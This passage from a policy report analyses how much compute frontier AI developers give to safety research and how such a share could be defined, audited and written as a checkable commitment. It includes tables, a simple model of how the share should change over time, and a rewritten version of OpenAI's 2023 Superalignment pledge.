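The comparison is also uncertain because the OpenAI figure might describe a quota, hours of use or a count of old chips, in any month of the team's existence. We can reasonably conclude only that Anthropic's safety research in one week of 2026 probably got a larger share of compute than OpenAI gave this one team. This doesn't show that Anthropic gave safety a higher priority than OpenAI did.

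The amounts are easier to rank than the shares. OpenAI's fleet had probably reached about 170,000 H100-equivalents by May 2024, so 1 to 2 percent of it was 1,700 to 3,400 H100-equivalents. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, using that much compute for a week would have cost between $0.4 million and $1.7 million. Anthropic spent an average of about $430 million a week on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $770 million a week in the third. A 4.4 percent share for safety would be $19 million to $34 million in an average week. Measured by cost, Anthropic's safety researchers therefore had more than ten times as much compute as the Superalignment team, largely because the whole industry had grown so much.

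### What one week can show

The share of compute a developer devotes to safety can change from week to week without any change in policy, because models go through a cycle of experiments, training and testing. A large training run lowers the share by adding to research compute, and it may also use chips normally assigned to the safety team. Testing before a release raises the share because evaluators need many chips for a few weeks.

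The hypothetical developer in this table gets new chips in time for its training run and switches some of them to serving customers when the run ends.

| Phase | Weeks | Research compute per week | Safety compute per week | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1 to 16 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Final training run | 17 to 30 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Testing before release | 31 to 34 | 150 | 18 | 12% |
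| Experiments for the next model | 35 to 52 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Over the year, safety gets 436 of 8,600 units, or 5.1 percent. The average of the 52 weekly percentages is 5.7 percent, which is too high because it gives the early weeks, when total use was small, as much weight as the larger weeks later. In about two-thirds of the weeks, the weekly percentage would differ from the yearly figure by nearly three percentage points or more.

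Because the share varies from week to week, a critic who wanted a low number could pick any of 14 weeks and accurately report 2 percent, while the company could pick a week of testing and accurately report 12 percent.

Anthropic's real share may be steadier than this. A large company trains and tests several models at once, so the rises and falls in their compute use partly cancel out. If Anthropic sets team quotas for months at a time, as OpenAI does, the safety team's compute won't change much from week to week. But total research compute can jump when a big run starts, and then safety's share falls even if the team keeps the same number of chips. To judge whether 6 percent was typical, an outsider would need to know what else Anthropic was running in mid-July.

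One week of data still shows that a frontier developer can sort its research compute, at least roughly, into safety and everything else. It also gives a baseline for later comparisons. If Anthropic labels another week in the same way, at a similar stage of its training cycle, and finds 3 percent, it will have some evidence that safety's share is falling.

Labelling a few more weeks would improve the yearly figure, but it would still depend on which weeks were chosen. Suppose the invented developer labels four weeks, spaced thirteen weeks apart. Starting with week 7 includes the testing before release and gives 6.2 percent, while starting with week 10 misses the testing and gives 4.6 percent. The developer could get a more accurate figure by labelling some weeks from each phase and weighting them by how much compute the phase used.

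## Writing a compute commitment that can be checked

Most of the requests that developers have received about safety compute are too vague to check. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. This sets a minimum share and identifies the budget it applies to, but the target is for money and doesn't specify how much should be compute.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate resources, including computational resources. It doesn't specify an amount of compute, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about what is appropriate.

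Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds board oversight. These measures concern how companies supervise their models, so a company could have excellent controls and still give safety research hardly any compute.

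IFP finds that US federal and state law also require little public disclosure of what companies do to automate AI research, a category in which it includes breakdowns of compute by task. The three federal bills it reviews would make developers report information such as risk assessments and serious incidents, but IFP describes no duty to report the share of compute devoted to safety research or to reach a set share. Other bills could contain such a duty. IFP wants companies to publish their compute breakdowns voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate. Its suggested breakdown separates pre-training from commercial inference, among other uses, but has no line for safety research.

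AI Futures Project makes the most precise proposal, with example minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies publish. The proposal specifies what the percentages are measured against and who would check them, and it includes rules meant to close loopholes. For instance, a developer could meet the customer minimum by serving an outside company that uses the model to generate training data and sells the data back. To prevent this, the group would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would also let developers meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which would have their own records of what they received.

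### How large a share, and when

The 25 percent is an example rather than the result of a calculation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of how a developer's split should change over time. In the model, all compute goes to capability research, safety research or customers, with assumed starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent.

The model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which compute doubles every six months. Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share slows it by about 29 percent. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and the speed of learning depends on safety's share, *s*:

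**speed of learning, relative to the start = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)**

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns from models already in use. Tripling safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 37 percent.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it comes from having a model of a certain capability for another month, and part from making the model more capable. Knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

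**danger = (danger from current capability + danger from new capability) × e⁻ˢ**

In this formula, the exponent is the stock of knowledge, not the share. A regulator tries to minimise the total danger, but can reduce the services customers receive during the period by at most 11.5 percent and can delay any level of capability by at most a year.

If customers supply the extra compute at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. The regulator can reduce the probability further by varying the share. The best schedule Gan found that still takes the extra compute from customers starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts that share in steps, reaching 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. Customers lose the same amount of service overall, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent.

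Compute used for safety research does more good early, because the knowledge it produces reduces all later danger. Customers also lose less, since the computing fleet is smaller and the models are less useful than they will be later.

The catastrophe percentages aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent. Starting from 25 percent instead, the varying schedule reduces the risk to 14 percent. The results are useful for comparing schedules within the model. Even the case for early compute depends on how Gan modeled learning. In the model, researchers learn as much from five percent of the fleet in the first month as in the last, when the fleet is eight times as large. If better models made safety research more than about three times as productive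 over the period, later compute could be more useful. Sutskever and Leike hoped for something like that when they planned to automate alignment research.

A company that promises a fixed share has to choose it before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan estimates the loss from choosing early by picking one constant split for 13 versions of the model. The versions differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and whether its results still apply to stronger AI models. Gan then compares that split with the one a regulator would have chosen if it had known which version was true.

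In the ten versions without spillover into capability, the fixed split does almost as well, with a probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher. With spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Safety work that also advances capability causes less delay and is less of a loss to customers, so an informed regulator could have required more of it. A company writing a commitment can therefore worry less about choosing exactly the right share and more about setting a date to review it, once there is evidence of spillover.

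Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the split. AI Futures Project doesn't assume this, which is partly why its minimum rises over time while Gan's falls. It starts at about 5 percent and increases to 25 percent as the rules are shown to work. If early safety compute is the most valuable, developers should test their labels and audits soon, while the minimum is still low.

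A safety minimum also doesn't specify where the compute must come from. In Gan's model, a developer loses less by taking it from customers if they can use the compute that capability research frees at the end of the period. But the developer loses less by taking it from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, as it may have at Anthropic in early 2026. AI Futures Project sets a minimum for customers as well, so the compute has to come from capability research.

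### A regular record of compute use

Chan and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, propose that companies record the FLOP they use at each stage of their work. This would help track how far AI is automating AI research, since more automation should move compute towards AI agents inside the company. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high because companies already track their compute.

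Their seven uses of compute don't separate safety from capability, but a second column could. The table adds one for a hypothetical developer with 1,000 units of compute.

| Use | All compute | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 150 | 0 |
| Mid-training | 50 | 0 |
| Post-training | 100 | 5 |
| Evaluation | 30 | 12 |
| Experiments | 250 | 28 |
| AI agents and other internal inference | 120 | 10 |
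| Serving customers | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 55 |

Anyone can calculate from this record that safety research uses 5.5 percent of all compute, or 7.9 percent of the 700 units that aren't used to serve customers, so the company no longer has to choose a single base for the percentage. But the second column is much harder to fill in than the first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may classify compute differently even in the first.

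They also rate the data as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productive its research is. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry, while outside organisations make estimates from public sources. An industry total would not show whether a particular company had kept its promise. If three companies of equal size had safety shares of 2, 5 and 11 percent, the industry share would be 6 percent, and nobody could tell from it that the first company had promised 5 percent and fallen short.

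Companies would collect these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that some might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Companies reporting the share of compute they devote to safety would instead be tempted to overstate it. Chan and colleagues propose a remedy that would work in both cases, which is that outside organisations could check the figures or collect them under a standard procedure.

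### Who could check a share

Different people hold the records that a checker would need.

| Record | Who has it | What it shows about quantity | What it shows about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and contracts | Finance staff, financial auditors | Compute the company paid for | Almost nothing |
| Usage records | Cloud provider | Chips supplied and when they ran | Sometimes training or inference |
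| Job-scheduler logs | Company's engineers | Chips and hours for each job | The job's owner |
| Project labels | Research managers | Hours per project, when joined to the logs | What the owner said the job was for |
| Code, data and results | Researchers | Little | Whether the job fits its label |
| Requests for chips | Managers, safety researchers | Compute the team asked for and didn't get | What the team wanted it for |

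A financial auditor could check the base by adding up the invoices from every cloud provider and comparing the total with the scheduler logs. If a company paid for 100 million chip-hours and its logs cover 92 million, the missing 8 million may come from idle or broken chips, or from a whole cluster that the company left out. Leaving those hours out of the base would raise the share of a safety team that used 5 million chip-hours from 5.0 to 5.4 percent.

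A cloud provider is a useful second source because it wants to bill for every hour, while a company exaggerating its safety share might prefer to report a smaller total. Gan cites Lennart Heim and colleagues, who found that providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference. That distinction wouldn't identify safety research, which involves both. A cloud provider also wouldn't be an independent check on Google, which is its own provider.

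The purpose of a computing job is harder to verify than the amount of compute it used. Several parties measure chip-hours for their own reasons, and their figures should roughly agree. But records of purpose mostly go back to the researcher who submitted the job, and the label, the project page and the quarterly report may all repeat what that researcher wrote. The computation itself doesn't always show the purpose either. Two teams could train the same model on the same examples of reward hacking, one to learn how the behaviour develops and the other to remove it from a product before launch.

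A checker can still catch large errors by reading the code and results of a sample of jobs. Each job's chance of selection should be proportional to its chip-hours, since a few big jobs use most of the compute. If 10 percent of the compute labelled as safety is mislabelled, a sample of 50 jobs has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled job. The chance falls to 64 percent if only 2 percent is mislabelled.

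Reviewers will still disagree about some jobs, so the result is best reported as a range. Suppose a company claims that 10 percent of its compute goes to safety research, and reviewers of 100 jobs sampled from that share accept 80, reject 8 and disagree about 12. The best estimate is then between 8 and 9.2 percent, with a sampling error of a little under one percentage point either way.

#### Assessors inside the company

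Outside reviewers need to work inside a company to check its compute commitment well. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, their access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible for the work, according to the company's list quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

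Access of that kind would help a checker judge purpose, but none of the four organisations is there to check how OpenAI divides its compute. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR is looking at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is looking at the internal workings of models in training.

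The terms of access would also matter for a compute check. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If a safety researcher told an assessor under these terms that managers kept refusing requests for chips, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation or a written record of the refusals to publish the claim.

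Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That frequency would suit reporting on a compute share, but compute isn't among the three areas the paper says assessors should cover first.

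Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's own safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. One such claim could be "Safety research received at least 10 percent of our research compute last quarter." The company would first have to define its terms, which would give the evaluator something definite to test.

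### The 2023 pledge, rewritten

OpenAI could have written a checkable pledge in less than a page. The version below counts compute as "secured" only if it is running, and it keeps the fixed base, because those readings are the easiest to audit.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Research on aligning superintelligence, by the Superalignment team and by other projects its leaders approve in writing |
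| Unit | H100-equivalent-years |
| Base | All chips running for OpenAI, owned or rented, including those that serve customers |
| Baseline date | 5 July 2023 |
| Total | 20 percent of the base, for four years |
| Yearly minimum | 15 percent of the base, averaged over each year from the baseline date |
| Counting rule | Chip time that the research uses, plus time the team turns down when its jobs could have started within a day. Time turned down can supply at most a fifth of the yearly minimum. Product safety training, filters and routine monitoring don't count |
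| Report | The percentage of the base delivered each quarter, published within 60 days, with used and declined time shown separately |
| Checker | An outside auditor for the quantities, and outside alignment researchers who review a sample of jobs |

If OpenAI had about 51,500 H100-equivalents at the time, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the research would get 10,300 of them on average and at least 7,725 in any year. The yearly minimums add up to three-quarters of the total. OpenAI could deliver the rest whenever the team had most use for it, such as in the fourth year, when the team hoped to be running many automated researchers.

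The commitment also needs a rule for reorganisations. If OpenAI closed the team, it would have to name a successor before the next quarter began, and the successor would inherit the remaining compute and the right to refuse chips. Without that rule, the company could close the only team able to complain that the compute hadn't arrived.

On these terms, OpenAI would have published its first report by early December 2023. If the team had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, its share was equivalent to about 1,700 to 3,400 H100s in spring 2024. Even with that many chips all year, the team would have received 22 to 44 percent of the yearly minimum. The shortfall would probably have been public months before the team broke up, and journalists wouldn't have needed anonymous sources to find it.

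The rewritten pledge is still small by 2026 because the fleet has grown so much. OpenAI could promise a lasting share by replacing the baseline date with "the average number of chips running in each quarter" and changing little else.

### Objections

Companies will say that these reports would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues take that concern seriously and note that many developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. But a percentage doesn't reveal the size of the fleet, which only the auditor needs to know. A quarterly series could still reveal when a large training run begins, because safety's share of research compute drops at that point. Publishing a few months late would remove most of that information's value. IFP considers the commercial worries manageable and thinks the public interest in knowing what companies are doing to automate research outweighs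 them.

A fixed minimum can also be too rigid. AI Futures Project points out that constant compute shares slow AI development most at fairly low levels of capability, when the group thinks extra time matters less. In principle it would prefer a limit on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that such a limit might do little for long-term alignment research, which doesn't lower this month's risk. A hostile government could also abuse subjective risk estimates more easily than a compute rule that applies equally to every company. These are good reasons to keep a research minimum even with a limit on risk. Measuring compute shares as a yearly average leaves room for a sudden change of plan, and a yearly review could change future minimums without excusing a company's failure to meet past ones.

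Relabelling is harder to prevent, because definitions sometimes need to change. The company should have to recalculate its target whenever it widens the category. Suppose it promised 10 percent of its compute, has reached 4 percent, and now wants to include monitoring that already took 5 percent when it made the promise. It can report 9 percent, but its target rises to 15 percent, so it is still 6 points short. Checking a sample of jobs would catch cruder relabelling, such as labelling an ordinary product experiment as safety research.

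The last worry is that researchers will waste compute to reach the number. The right to turn chips down helps, because the team can leave some of them idle without the company breaching its commitment. The limit on that right matters too, because without it a company could appoint a team that turned down nearly everything. If the team often has more chips than it can use, the company could donate the surplus to outside safety researchers, as AI Futures Project would allow. Those researchers might not get access to the company's unreleased models, so the donated compute would suit some projects better than others. But many of them have experiments they can't afford to run, and they would have little reason to repeat old ones to help a company reach its target.
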